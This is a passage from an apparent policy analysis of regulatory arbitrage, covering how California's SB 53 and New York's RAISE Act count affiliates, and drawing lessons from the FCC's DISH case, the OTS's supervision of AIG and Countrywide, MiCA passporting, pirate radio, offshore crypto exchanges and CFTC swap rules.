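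The companies made real changes in 2018. They ended the contracts under which DISH managed their networks, and they could now set their own salaries. DISH converted most of its loans into preferred shares, which left each company with $500 million of debt plus interest. The window for using the put option grew from 30 days to 90, and a second window was added in the sixth year.

But DISH could still block significant borrowing, and it gained a veto over leasing out major assets, including the licences. The companies' own expert thought leasing was one way they could become independent. In 2020 the FCC again refused the credits, and in June 2022 the court upheld its decision. Judge Millett accepted that DISH had fewer vetoes than before, but found that the ones it kept covered the most important decisions.

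SNR's owners used their put option in 2021, and Northstar's owners used theirs in 2022. This fits the FCC's prediction that they would sell to DISH, although by then both companies had lost their discount.

The test was slow to apply, and its result was hard to predict. The auction began in November 2014, and the final appeals court ruling came more than seven years later. FCC staff had previously given credits to small firms whose investors supervised them extensively, and Northstar argued that it could not have known how much control the FCC would allow. The court answered that earlier staff decisions did not bind the Commission, and that the Commission's published guidance had described a put option very similar to this one. A developer would have a stronger complaint under an AI law that offered no guidance.

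### How AI laws count affiliates

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put their heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies the term to any frontier developer that, "together with its affiliates", took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". Control may be indirect, so Corvid and Pell's revenues would still be counted together if they added a holding company between them.

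The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. It adds that a "person" can be a "group of persons acting in concert", which would be useful against several investors who each hold a small stake on behalf of one buyer.

*More on SB 53*, a commentary on the California bill, points out that the revenue threshold counts all of a company's revenue, not only what it earns from AI. A small AI laboratory controlled by a supermarket chain could therefore be classed as a large frontier developer.

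Neither law defines "control", so a court would have to decide whether it means a majority of votes or includes real power gained in other ways. Suppose Corvid earns $2 billion a year from other products. Pell earns $50 million and has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which makes it a frontier developer. Corvid owns 30 per cent of Pell's voting shares, and Pell's founders own the rest. Corvid also has the powers listed in the table above and can veto loans to Pell from anyone else.

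If only a majority of the votes counts as control, Corvid is not an affiliate:

- Revenue counted: Pell's own $50 million.
- Result: Pell is at one tenth of the threshold and is not a large frontier developer.

If de facto control counts, Corvid's revenue is added:

- Revenue counted: $50 million + $2 billion = $2.05 billion.
- Result: Pell is at about four times the threshold and is a large frontier developer.

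Corvid's loan to Pell is probably the best evidence of control. If Corvid lent $1 billion at 8 per cent, the interest would be $80 million a year, more than Pell's revenue. Pell could not pay that without new money, and it could not borrow elsewhere without Corvid's consent.

Choosing a different percentage would not solve the problem. An equity threshold of 50 per cent would have caught DISH, which had 85 per cent, but not Corvid. Lowering it to 25 per cent would catch Corvid, but Corvid could then reduce its stake to 24 per cent and keep the loan and the vetoes. To escape a de facto test, Corvid would have to give up its power over Pell's borrowing and releases, and might then see little point in the arrangement.

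If a firm instead gave Pell the same money on ordinary terms, with a veto over only the sale of major assets and the issue of new shares, and Pell could borrow and release models freely, Pell would probably still count as small under either test. That seems right, since small developers need outside money and most investors do not run the companies they invest in.

The classification matters because of the duties that follow:

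| | Frontier developer below the revenue threshold | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Safety framework | Not required | Must publish it and follow it |
| Serious safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Not required | Must send them to the state, normally every three months |
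| Ownership statement in New York | Not required | Required |
| Penalties for breaking the reporting duties | Neither law sets a civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation in California; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York |

If Pell counted as a small firm, it would still have to report a serious incident. But it would face no civil penalty under either law for failing to do so, because those penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

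### Which meaning of control a court might choose

California company law supports both readings. The Corporations Code generally defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, but for certain transactions it means more than half of the voting power. The general definition is the more natural choice for SB 53, because the Act's definition of "affiliate" closely resembles the Code's and the legislature asked courts to interpret the Act liberally. Corvid could still make a respectable argument for the voting-power definition until a court or the legislature settled the matter.

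New York may find it easier to define control. The office that administers the RAISE Act is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises insurers. New York insurance law defines control as the power to direct a company's management, including by contract, and presumes that anyone with 10 per cent of the votes has it. The office can make rules to implement the RAISE Act and could adopt a similar definition. It could also publish examples, as the FCC did, so that developers would know which loans and vetoes were likely to count as control.

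SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any needed changes to the law's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, partly to ensure that "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced developers. Pell, with $1 billion of Corvid's money, is well-resourced by any ordinary standard. But the Department must also favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify, and a case-by-case test does poorly on both counts. A reasonable compromise would be to presume control at a fixed percentage and test for de facto control below it, as American banking law already does.

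### Who would find out

The FCC needed more than a good definition to stop DISH. It required each winning bidder that claimed a discount to hand over every agreement affecting its status and prove that it qualified. Other companies could object, and several did. The bidders had also promised to pay the full price if the FCC refused the discount, so they could not keep the money during the dispute.

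Under the AI laws, a developer decides for itself whether it is large. If Pell decides it isn't, it doesn't have to send anyone its loan agreement with Corvid, and no official has to approve the decision. The RAISE Act gives rivals and customers no right to sue over a violation, and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53.

New York's ownership statement does not solve this problem. Under the New York State Legislature's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it. Only large frontier developers have to file the statement, so if Pell wrongly treats itself as small, the state never receives the document that would name Corvid as a part-owner. The statement also doesn't cover lending, so a developer that files one need not mention a loan and a veto that give someone else control.

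BCCI's first four buyers each stayed below the same 5 per cent threshold. The New York rule is better than a list of registered shareholders because it covers beneficial owners, so BCCI would have counted as the owner of nearly 20 per cent. But the developer files the list, and it may know no more about its real owners than First American's directors said they knew about theirs. For a developer whose parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50 per cent, so an investor with 49 per cent would not be listed.

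The penalty for leaving false information uncorrected is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any other penalty under the Act. By comparison, DISH's two bidders stood to gain $3.3 billion. The daily fine would hardly deter a developer that wanted to conceal who controlled it.

Employees could expose such an arrangement, but SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The people most likely to have read Pell's loan agreement work in its finance or legal departments and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit could investigate a developer that failed to register, but it would first need a reason to suspect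 that developer.

A simple remedy would be to make every frontier developer, large or small, file a short statement naming its main owners, its largest lenders and anyone who can veto a release. The compute threshold already limits how many companies would have to file, and New York's office may be able to require something like this under its power to add reporting duties. Officials could then ask for the contracts when a company with little revenue has paid for a very large training run.

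A firm with little revenue but a lot of money would often have no hidden owner. A new developer with $50 million in revenue might have raised $5 billion from forty investment funds, none of which controls it. It would count as small under both a share-ownership test and a de facto control test, yet it could afford to train a model as dangerous as any of its rivals'. The research-spending trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion on research in a year, whoever had supplied the money.

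## Can a firm choose the most lenient regulator within a shared market?

American banks can partly choose who supervises them, because a bank's supervisor depends on its type of charter, or banking licence. Until 2011 a company could run a national bank under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or a savings bank, also called a thrift, under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS). Savings banks lent mostly to home buyers, but both kinds could take deposits and make mortgages across the country. A firm could therefore change its regulator without leaving the market or hiding its owners. The OTS supervised both the insurer AIG and the mortgage lender Countrywide. In 2008 AIG needed a government rescue and Countrywide sold itself to Bank of America.

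### How AIG came under the OTS

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts and the companies that owned them, so it supervised the whole group of any insurer that owned even one small thrift.

Several accounts say that AIG got there by buying a thrift. CBS News' *Did AIG Find the Dumbest Regulator in Town?* says AIG bought the thrift, in Newport Beach, California, in June 1999. ProPublica also describes a purchase, as did New York's insurance superintendent in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee.

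The agency's own records show that they are wrong. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *Approval of Applications for Permission to Organize a Federal Savings Bank* (9 December 1999) let AIG set up a new bank in Wilmington, Delaware, which opened in 2000. American Banker's *AIG Becomes One Of The Last Insurers To Get Thrift Charter* reported at the time that AIG had waited more than two years for permission.

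The Newport Beach thrift was Standard Pacific Savings, and its buyer was a different insurer, American General of Houston. The Office of Thrift Supervision approved the sale in April 1999, according to its *OTS Approves American General's Acquisition of Standard Pacific* (1999), and the parties expected to complete it by the end of June. AIG bought American General in 2001, so later writers probably merged the two stories.

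The correction matters because a firm that buys a licensed shell may be trying to avoid the scrutiny that applicants face. AIG went through that scrutiny and accepted 19 conditions. The conditions included that at least 40 per cent of the new bank's directors come from outside AIG, and that the bank make no major change to its business plan if the OTS objected. None of them dealt with derivatives, which later brought AIG down. A stricter rule on changes of control would have made no difference, because AIG applied for a licence for a new bank and did not buy an existing one.

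AIG may not have been looking for a lenient regulator either. Congress had just passed a law that stopped most companies with non-financial businesses from getting a thrift. AIG, which owned a ski resort in Vermont, was among the last to get one under the old rules. An analyst told American Banker that AIG wanted a charter "in their back pocket".

Whatever the motive, AIG's ownership of a very small bank determined who supervised the whole group. In *Statement of Michael E. Finn* (Finn, 2010), an OTS regional director put the bank's assets at $1.1 billion, while the group had about $1 trillion at the end of 2007. In January 2007 the OTS learned that European authorities considered its supervision of AIG equivalent to what EU law required.

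### What the inquiry commission concluded

AIG's trouble came largely from its subsidiary AIG Financial Products, which did much of its business in London. The subsidiary sold credit default swaps, contracts under which the seller pays if a loan or bond goes bad. By December 2005 it had $80 billion of such commitments. When the American housing market fell, the subsidiary's customers demanded more cash as security than AIG could raise. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent AIG $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 per cent.

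Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011) reprints the findings of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis. The commission found that AIG had engaged in regulatory arbitrage by building a major business in an unregulated product, credit default swaps, locating much of it in London and "selecting a weak federal regulator". That regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), lacked the ability to supervise a company of AIG's size and did not understand that it was responsible for all of it. But the commission blamed AIG's failure mainly on its decision to sell so many swaps without setting money aside, and on the deregulation that had allowed this.

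Finn defended the agency by pointing out that AIG Financial Products was in business long before the OTS arrived. He added that Congress had given the OTS power over parent companies mainly to protect the thrifts they owned. But according to CBS News, Scott Polakoff, the acting head of the OTS, had admitted to a Senate committee in 2009 that the agency should have told AIG to stop selling the swaps before December 2005. If the OTS had the power to do that, its narrow mandate does not explain why it didn't.

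The banking lawyer Mike Roster, interviewed in NPR's *Regulating AIG*, thought that any regulator would have missed the danger. He may be right, since federal law had largely exempted the swaps from regulation. AIG is therefore good evidence that a huge firm can end up with a supervisor that can't understand it, but weaker evidence that the Federal Reserve or the OCC would have prevented the collapse.

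### Countrywide and the fees

The evidence is better on why Countrywide moved. Its bank had a national charter, so the OCC supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve supervised the parent. In March 2007 the OTS let the bank become a thrift and took over supervision of both companies. Countrywide's chief executive, Angelo Mozilo, said the change "aligns the regulatory supervision of the company with our strategic objectives", as National Mortgage News reported.

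A former Countrywide executive told the Washington Post that the OTS would be "more lenient". He gave the example of appraisers, who value a house before a lender accepts it as security. A loan officer who wants a deal to go through has a reason to pick an appraiser who will value the house highly. The OCC and the Federal Reserve did not let loan officers at large banks help choose the appraiser, but the executive said the OTS promoted its "more liberal interpretation" of this restriction.

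Countrywide had already made many of its worst loans by March 2007, so the Office of Thrift Supervision cannot have caused most of the company's losses. The case shows only that leniency attracted a large lender.

The agency had a financial reason to attract firms. A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, explains that the OTS was funded by fees from the institutions it regulated, and that larger institutions generally paid more. Washington Mutual, the largest thrift it regulated, provided up to 15 per cent of the agency's fee income, according to the Treasury's inspector general. If Washington Mutual had changed its charter, the OTS would have lost that money.

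NPR traces the problem to the agency's creation in 1989, when hundreds of thrifts were failing and OTS staff, fearing for their jobs, went to industry meetings to promote the agency's services. By the 2000s the OTS was calling the banks it oversaw "customers". At a 2003 event to promote deregulation, OTS director James Gilleran brought a chainsaw to cut through a stack of rules, while other officials brought garden shears.

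One lenient agency could also hold up the others. In late 2005 the OCC wanted the federal banking regulators to jointly tell lenders to check that borrowers could still afford their payments after a low introductory rate ended. According to ProPublica, John Reich, then the OTS director, resisted, and the proposal made little progress until a congressional committee started asking questions in September 2006.

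The OCC depended on fees too. *Neglect and Inaction*, by the advocacy group Center for Responsible Lending, accuses both agencies of avoiding action that might drive banks to another regulator. But depending on fees does not seem to be enough to make an agency lenient, because the OCC was the stricter of the two in both episodes.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The agency gave up its powers in July 2011 and closed that October. The OCC took over federal thrifts, and the Federal Reserve took over their parent companies. This closed the route that AIG had used, because the parent of a thrift now has the same supervisor as the parent of a national bank. The Act also generally stops a bank from switching between federal and state charters while it is under a serious enforcement order. A healthy bank can still choose either charter, and the OCC still relies on fees for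 its funding.

### One crypto licence for 27 countries

In the EU, a crypto firm's choice of country determines its main supervisor. Under the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA), a firm licensed in one member state can operate across the EU, and the national authority that licensed it remains its main supervisor wherever its customers are. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) tries to keep national practice consistent. In January 2025, it published guidance for authorities handling applications, partly to prevent regulatory arbitrage.

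That year ESMA also reviewed how Malta had licensed one crypto firm, which it did not name. Malta had regulated crypto since 2018 and was quick to grant licences under the new law. According to BusinessNow.mt, the review, published on 10 July 2025, found that Malta fully met expectations on resources and largely met them on supervision. It found that Malta only partially met them on authorisation, because it had granted the licence while several "material issues" were unresolved. According to CoinGeek, ESMA thought the process "should have been more thorough" but praised the Maltese authority's expertise.

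Malta's regulator, the MFSA (2025), welcomed ESMA's finding that it largely met expectations overall. That is accurate, but weak authorisation is the most serious weakness under passporting, because a firm licensed in one member state can operate in the others. ESMA's review of one licence cannot show whether Malta was more lenient than other countries, since ESMA did not examine their decisions in the same way.

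In September 2025 the market regulators of France, Austria and Italy called for ESMA to supervise the largest crypto firms directly. *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European* (2025), published by the AMF, France's regulator, reports "major differences" between national authorities and argues that only central supervision would prevent firms from choosing countries opportunistically. The head of the AMF accused crypto platforms of "regulatory shopping" in Reuters' *France aims to restrict crypto license 'passporting' in EU regulatory showdown* (2025). She did not rule out refusing to recognise a licence granted in another EU country, but called this an "atomic weapon", legally complex and bad for the single market.

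The three regulators gave no examples of lenient decisions. France has also long wanted a stronger ESMA, which has its headquarters in Paris. Reuters noted that Coinbase had obtained its licence in Luxembourg and Gemini in Malta, but a firm may choose a country for its language, taxes or experienced officials. The public evidence makes it plausible that firms choose regulators for their leniency under MiCA, but it doesn't show how many do.

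The European Commission proposed central supervision in December 2025, and the other institutions disagree about how far it should go:

| Institution | Date of position | Crypto firms that ESMA would supervise |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | December 2025 | All |
| Council (national governments) | 9 October 2026 | Only the most significant cross-border firms at first |
| European Central Bank (opinion only) | 18 November 2026 | All |
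| European Parliament's economic committee | 7 December 2026 | Significant firms |

The committee adopted its position by 38 votes to 8, according to Asset Servicing Times' *ECON votes to adopt MISP*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so national authorities remain in charge for now.

Mulder (2026), a public-affairs consultant writing in *EU Friday*, estimates that the Council's version would cover only ten to fifteen crypto firms. National authorities, sitting together on an ESMA board, could also pause most decisions about those firms.

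A rule that covers only significant firms gives a firm a reason to stay just below the threshold. MiCA already classes a crypto firm as significant if it averages 15 million active users in the EU over a calendar year. If the law counted each licensed company separately, a group with 18 million users could split them between two companies with 9 million each, and both would keep their national supervisors. CryptoDesk's *La BCE veut placer les grandes plateformes crypto sous la supervision* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank wants the test to include transaction volumes and the activities of the whole group. This would make such a split much less useful.

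### How strong is the pull of lighter rules?

Buchak, Matvos, Piskorski and Seru (2018), in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, studied American home loans between 2007 and 2015. In that period, shadow banks, which are lenders that do not take deposits and so escape many banking rules, nearly doubled their share of new home loans.

Buchak and colleagues tested whether regulation was responsible by studying four changes that burdened banks: higher capital requirements, less favourable treatment of the rights to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier loans, and the closure of the OTS, which put thrifts under the OCC. Each change affected some places more than others because local lenders differed. They compared how lending changed in heavily and lightly affected places, a method called difference-in-differences. In all four cases, banks retreated more where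 the change affected them more, and shadow banks took over part of the lost business.

The OTS result supports Countrywide's view of the agency. If the OTS had been as strict as the OCC, moving thrifts to the OCC should have had little effect on their lending.

Buchak and colleagues then built a model of the mortgage market and estimated that regulation explained about 60 per cent of the growth in shadow banks and technology about 30 per cent. These estimates depend more on modelling assumptions than the local comparisons do. They also describe customers moving from regulated lenders to shadow banks, not firms changing their own regulator. American home buyers could choose among many lenders, but a company that wants a frontier model has only a few developers to choose from, so the 60 per cent estimate does not apply to AI.

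Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, studied bank purchases announced between 1995 and 2012, 7,297 of them within one country and 916 across borders. They scored countries' banking rules and found that cross-border buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the target banks' countries. This is consistent with banks buying foreign banks to get lighter regulation.

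But Karolyi and Taboada took share price movements as a sign that the purchases were mostly benign, perhaps because well-supervised buyers run the banks better. They measured how prices moved around each announcement, beyond what the market as a whole would explain. The gains for the bank being bought, and for both banks combined, were larger when the buyer came from a stricter country.

Share prices can't settle that question. They reflect what shareholders expect to gain, and shareholders can also gain when a bank takes risks at the expense of depositors or taxpayers. Countries with strict rules may also have richer banks with more money for foreign purchases, and statistical adjustments can only partly allow for this. The sample leaves out buyers that regulators discouraged before they announced a deal. Since the reforms after BCCI, a buyer's home authority has also been expected to supervise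 its foreign banks, so buying a bank in a lenient country does not necessarily free the buyer from its home supervisor.

### Who supervises a frontier developer

The EU has avoided MiCA's problem for the largest AI models. Under the AI Act, only the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can enforce the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models. If Arland and Besmark, the two countries in the Corvid example, both belonged to the EU, Corvid would have the same supervisor for its model after moving its head office from one to the other. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative in a member state, but choosing Malta over France would not get it a more lenient supervisor.

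Under EU privacy law, by contrast, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base usually leads cross-border cases. Many American technology companies have that base in Ireland, so the Irish authority leads many of the largest cases. If the AI Act had followed that model, a frontier developer could have chosen which country's authority examined its safety measures by choosing where to put its main European office.

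A single supervisor also removes the pressure that fees put on the OTS, since a developer that dislikes the AI Office cannot switch to a rival office. But no stricter authority can make up for the AI Office's failures on these duties. If it lacked the skill to understand frontier models, as the OTS failed to understand AIG, supervision would be weak across the whole EU.

National authorities do supervise many products built with AI, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these products have less to gain from a lenient home regulator than crypto firms do, because each country can act against unsafe products on its own market. Providers have more room for choice where the Act requires a certificate from an outside testing body. They can generally hire an approved body in any member state and use its certificate throughout the EU. A testing body that wants more customers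 has much the same reason to be lenient as the OTS had. General-purpose models do not need this certificate, so the problem concerns certain AI products more than frontier developers.

American states use different tests to classify AI developers, but a developer cannot choose which state's test applies to it. California and New York would not class a developer with $100 million in revenue as a large frontier developer, even if it spent $900 million a year on a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, because its revenue is below $500 million. Michigan's proposed law, which counts spending, could cover the same developer in full, and the developer could not ask Michigan to apply California's test instead.

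A bank can change its regulator by changing its charter. When Countrywide became a thrift, the Office of Thrift Supervision replaced the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as its regulator. An AI developer that registers in New York, however, still has to comply with California's law, so each new state law can add duties but cannot normally remove another state's. California's SB 53 has one small exception, which lets the state accept incident reports made under a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as its own.

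None of the three federal licensing bills would let a developer choose a rival agency. The FRONTIER Act could still allow a similar choice among the private assessors it would license. If a developer could choose its assessor, pay it and replace it after a bad report, the assessors would have to compete for a handful of very large customers. Losing one of these customers could hurt an assessor far more than losing Washington Mutual would have hurt the OTS.

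Congress could prevent this by having the regulator assign assessors and pay them from a levy on all developers. If it let developers choose their assessors, it could at least stop them from switching while a serious safety finding was unresolved, much as it did for banks under enforcement orders.

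## Can a firm serve a country's customers from outside it?

A firm that dislikes every regulator in a market can try to sell into that market from outside. International law generally lets a country make rules about conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, but its officials can normally enforce those rules only on its own territory or with another country's consent. *The Suppression of Pirate Radio Broadcasting* (Robertson, 1982) applies this distinction to the radio stations that moved onto ships in the 1960s to escape European broadcasting law. The distinction also helps explain what happened to offshore crypto exchanges and how far the EU AI Act can reach a developer with no office in Europe.

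### Radio from the North Sea

In the early 1960s most European governments ran radio as a state monopoly, with no advertising and little pop music. Entrepreneurs anchored ships just outside territorial waters, which then ended three nautical miles from the British coast, and broadcast records and advertisements to listeners on land. As many as eleven offshore stations operated in the mid-1960s. Radio Caroline, the best known, began broadcasting in March 1964, and a 1966 survey it paid for estimated its audience at more than eight million.

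The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telephones, prohibited broadcasting from ships in 1959 but had no power to enforce the ban. Flags of convenience protected the ships, because normally only the country whose flag a ship flies can board it on the high seas.

Stations on fixed platforms had less protection. Dutch officials landed on one in 1964 and shut down its transmitter, and no other country protested. In the same year Britain redrew its sea boundary so that it included several abandoned wartime forts in the Thames estuary that broadcasters were already using or later occupied.

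Britain acted against the ships by targeting the people who kept them running. The UK Parliament's *Marine, &c. Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967* made it a crime to bring a station food or fuel from Britain, ferry its staff, repair its transmitter, advertise on it or publish its programme times. British citizens who worked as announcers on a foreign ship also committed an offence. The maximum sentence was two years in prison. The Act made exceptions for rescuing a ship in distress and helping someone who was ill.

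Parliament had expected advertisers to try to avoid the law. The law treated an advertisement as taking place wherever people received it, so signing the contract abroad did not exempt a company. If a broadcast implied that a company had paid for a programme, the company had to prove that it had not paid.

Robertson thought this approach was well chosen because a station broadcasting to Britain could buy fuel in another country but could hardly find advertisers there. Only companies that sold to British listeners had a reason to advertise on it.

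### How far the 1967 law worked

Radio London and Radio 270 closed in August 1967, when the British law took effect. Caroline's two ships kept broadcasting, with supplies from the Netherlands, which did not outlaw offshore stations on ships until 1974. Caroline mixed dummy advertisements with real ones so that prosecutors could not tell who had paid. In March 1968 a Dutch supply company took Caroline off the air by seizing both ships over unpaid bills. The British law may well have caused those debts by driving away advertisers.

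The BBC started Radio 1, a pop station, six weeks after the law took effect, and hired many of the offshore presenters. This makes the law's effect hard to measure. Robertson believed the offshore stations would probably have gone out of business within weeks if ordinary stations had copied their programmes.

Caroline came back in 1972 on one of its old ships, which operated from the Netherlands and then, after the Dutch ban, from Spain. The ship sank in a storm in 1980. Robertson judged in 1982 that the measures had been effective, but Caroline returned in 1983 on a larger ship. This ship was officially managed from North America and carried American and Canadian advertising, but in practice boats from France and Britain still supplied it.

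The British government then began to act at sea as well. In 1987 it extended territorial waters to twelve nautical miles, which forced the ship to move to a rougher anchorage. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, a minister told Parliament in May 1988 that the government was considering stronger powers to enforce the 1967 Act. Dutch officials raided the ship in August 1989 and removed most of its equipment, arguing that its Panamanian registration had lapsed and no country protected it. Amendments recorded in Hansard (1990) made it an offence to manage or finance an offshore station from Britain. Others restricted broadcasts from specified areas of the high seas unless another country's law authorised them.

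*Sinking the radio pirates* (2011) argues that action at sea was more awkward for Britain than action on land, because Britain had long defended the freedom of the seas. Action on land was legally simple and removed most of the stations. But it did not stop one determined operator that could run on very little money, and for seven years a neighbouring country with no equivalent law undermined it. The Council of Europe had drawn up a treaty in 1965 to deal with this problem, but it helped only where governments passed the laws it called for.

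### Three exchanges and their American customers

Crypto exchanges could serve customers from abroad more easily than Radio Caroline, which needed a ship and deliveries of fuel. An exchange in the Seychelles could take orders from New York through a website. BitMEX, Binance and FTX were all legally based outside the United States, but American authorities eventually took action against all three.

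| Exchange | Legal home | Customers | Basis of the American claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitMEX | Seychelles | Worldwide, including Americans | American customers and offices; no licence; no proper identity checks | $100 million civil penalty in 2021; guilty pleas by founders and company; pardons in 2025 |
| Binance | Cayman Islands holding company; no declared headquarters for years | Worldwide, including Americans it had said it would block | American customers; no registration; breaches of sanctions | Guilty plea and more than $4.3 billion in penalties in 2023; founder served four months in prison and received a pardon in 2025 |
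| FTX | Antigua and Barbuda, with headquarters in the Bahamas | Worldwide; a separate company served Americans | Fraud involving American investors, lenders and bank accounts | Bankruptcy in 2022; founder sentenced to 25 years in 2024 |

BitMEX was registered in the Seychelles but had extensive ties to the United States. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2020) alleged that the company had never had an employee in the Seychelles, that it had worked from places including New York, San Francisco and Milwaukee, and that two of its three founders were American citizens. It also alleged that at least 85,000 accounts with some connection to the United States had deposited bitcoin worth more than $11 billion. Until August 2020, customers needed only an email address to open an account, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Crypto Brief* (2025).

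The complaint treated BitMEX's five companies as one business because they shared offices, staff, directors and a website. This prevented the founders from arguing that the Seychelles company served the customers while a different company employed the Americans. A regulator could likewise treat Nussbaum's imaginary offshore AI firm and any related companies as one business.

The consent order of August 2021 required BitMEX to pay a $100 million penalty. The CFTC's *Federal Court Orders BitMEX to Pay $100 Million* (2021) reports that BitMEX also certified that it had blocked all Americans from trading and had closed its American operations, apart from some technical and security staff. Regulators in Hong Kong, Bermuda and the Seychelles helped with the case. A company that registers in a country because the rules there are light may find that the country's authorities have little reason to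 protect it.

BitMEX collected more than $1 billion in fees, according to the CFTC, and the civil penalty and a later criminal fine of $100 million together came to at most a fifth of that. The criminal charges against the founders were probably harder to ignore. Police arrested one founder in Massachusetts in October 2020, and the other two travelled to the United States the next year to surrender. All three pleaded guilty in 2022, agreed to forfeit $10 million each and received probation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Pardons BitMEX Crypto Exchange Co-Founder Arthur Hayes* (2025).

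Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, lived in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States, but he flew to Seattle in November 2023 to plead guilty. Whatever his reasons, a worldwide exchange needs banks, business partners and licences in other countries, which are hard to keep while American prosecutors are pursuing the company. The CFTC had alleged that Binance's staff helped valuable American customers hide where they were, for instance by opening accounts through foreign shell companies. After years without a declared headquarters, Binance has since obtained a licence in Abu Dhabi.

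FTX was more careful about which customers it accepted. Its main exchange officially refused Americans. Johnson, the CFTC commissioner who wanted a power to vet the buyers of exchanges, said this was partly why American regulators had seen so little of what the exchange was doing. They did supervise LedgerX, the licensed exchange that FTX had bought. Prosecutors reached FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, only after about $8 billion of customers' money was missing. Bahamian police arrested him in December 2022 at the Americans' request, and he was in New York nine days later.

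Excluding American customers kept regulators away from FTX's main business until it collapsed. It did not protect against a fraud charge, because the money had passed through American banks and much of it had come from American investors. This is a poor result for a safety rule, which is meant to test the product before anything goes wrong.

Political support can also undo a punishment. In March 2025 President Trump pardoned BitMEX and its founders. The company's pardon wiped out the $100 million criminal fine that a judge had imposed two months earlier, though not the civil penalty. A former government pardon attorney told The Intercept (2025) that, as far as she knew, no president had ever granted a full pardon to a corporation. Trump pardoned Zhao in October. Future founders of offshore firms may reasonably think that their personal risk has fallen.

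### Singapore acts on its own exporters

All of those cases began in the customers' country, but the country a firm operates from can also set rules, as Singapore has. Since 30 June 2025, a company that offers crypto services from Singapore has needed a licence even if all its customers are abroad. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, said it would generally not grant one. It allowed no transition period, and offenders face up to three years in prison.

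The authority explained that it could not properly supervise business that took place entirely in other countries, and that Singapore's reputation would suffer if the business turned out to be criminal. Action by Singapore makes up for a weakness in the customers' countries, because the Singaporean police can enter an office in Singapore and those countries' officials have no power to do so.

The rule removes firms from Singapore but does not necessarily stop their activities. Some exchanges reportedly planned to move staff to Dubai or Hong Kong. The rule also depends on the host government caring about harm to foreigners, or at least about its own reputation, so a government that wants offshore business would not pass it.

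An AI law could work the same way, by requiring a licence from any developer that trains or runs a frontier model in the country, wherever its customers live. The EU AI Act instead applies mostly to products supplied or used in the EU, so a developer in Paris that sold only to customers in Asia would largely fall outside it.

### How a guarantee moved a swap out of reach

American banks found a way around American rules on swaps that involved hiding no customers and moving hardly any staff. A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something like an interest rate. In 2008, AIG's London subsidiary showed that swaps sold abroad could ruin an American parent company. In 2010, Congress gave the CFTC power over foreign swaps with a direct and significant connection to American commerce.

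The agency published its interpretation of that power in July 2013. For many swaps between two foreign companies, the agency's authority depended on whether an American parent had guaranteed one side's debts.

Suppose the London affiliate of a New York bank sells a swap to a German bank. If the parent guarantees the affiliate, the German bank can demand payment from the parent when the affiliate cannot pay. The loss would then fall on an American company, so American rules on clearing and trading could apply. If the parent removes the guarantee, the German bank has a legal claim only against the affiliate, and the contract is between two foreign companies, even though the traders, the customer and the size of the swap can all stay the same.

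By 2014 several of the largest American dealers, including Citigroup, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, had openly and lawfully removed guarantees from swaps with foreign customers. The customers gave up some protection, though many probably assumed that a famous bank would never let its London affiliate fail. Citigroup had given them reason to think so in December 2007, when it took $49 billion of assets from investment funds onto its own books although it had no legal obligation to.

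The CFTC tried several repairs:

- In November 2013 its staff announced that certain rules would apply if people in the United States had arranged a swap, even for a foreign affiliate. Banks objected, the staff repeatedly postponed the policy, and the agency withdrew it in 2020.
- In May 2016 it adopted a rule on margin, the security that each side of a swap must post. The rule reached foreign subsidiaries whose results appear in an American parent's consolidated accounts, with or without a guarantee. It covered only dealers that had no banking regulator to set their margin.
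- In October 2016 it proposed to use the same accounting test more widely, but never adopted the proposal.
- In July 2020 it adopted a narrower test by three votes to two. A foreign subsidiary without a guarantee could count as a "significant risk subsidiary" if its American parent had more than $50 billion in assets and the subsidiary was large enough within the group. The rule exempted subsidiaries of bank holding companies that the Federal Reserve supervised, which took out most of the affiliates that had caused the argument.

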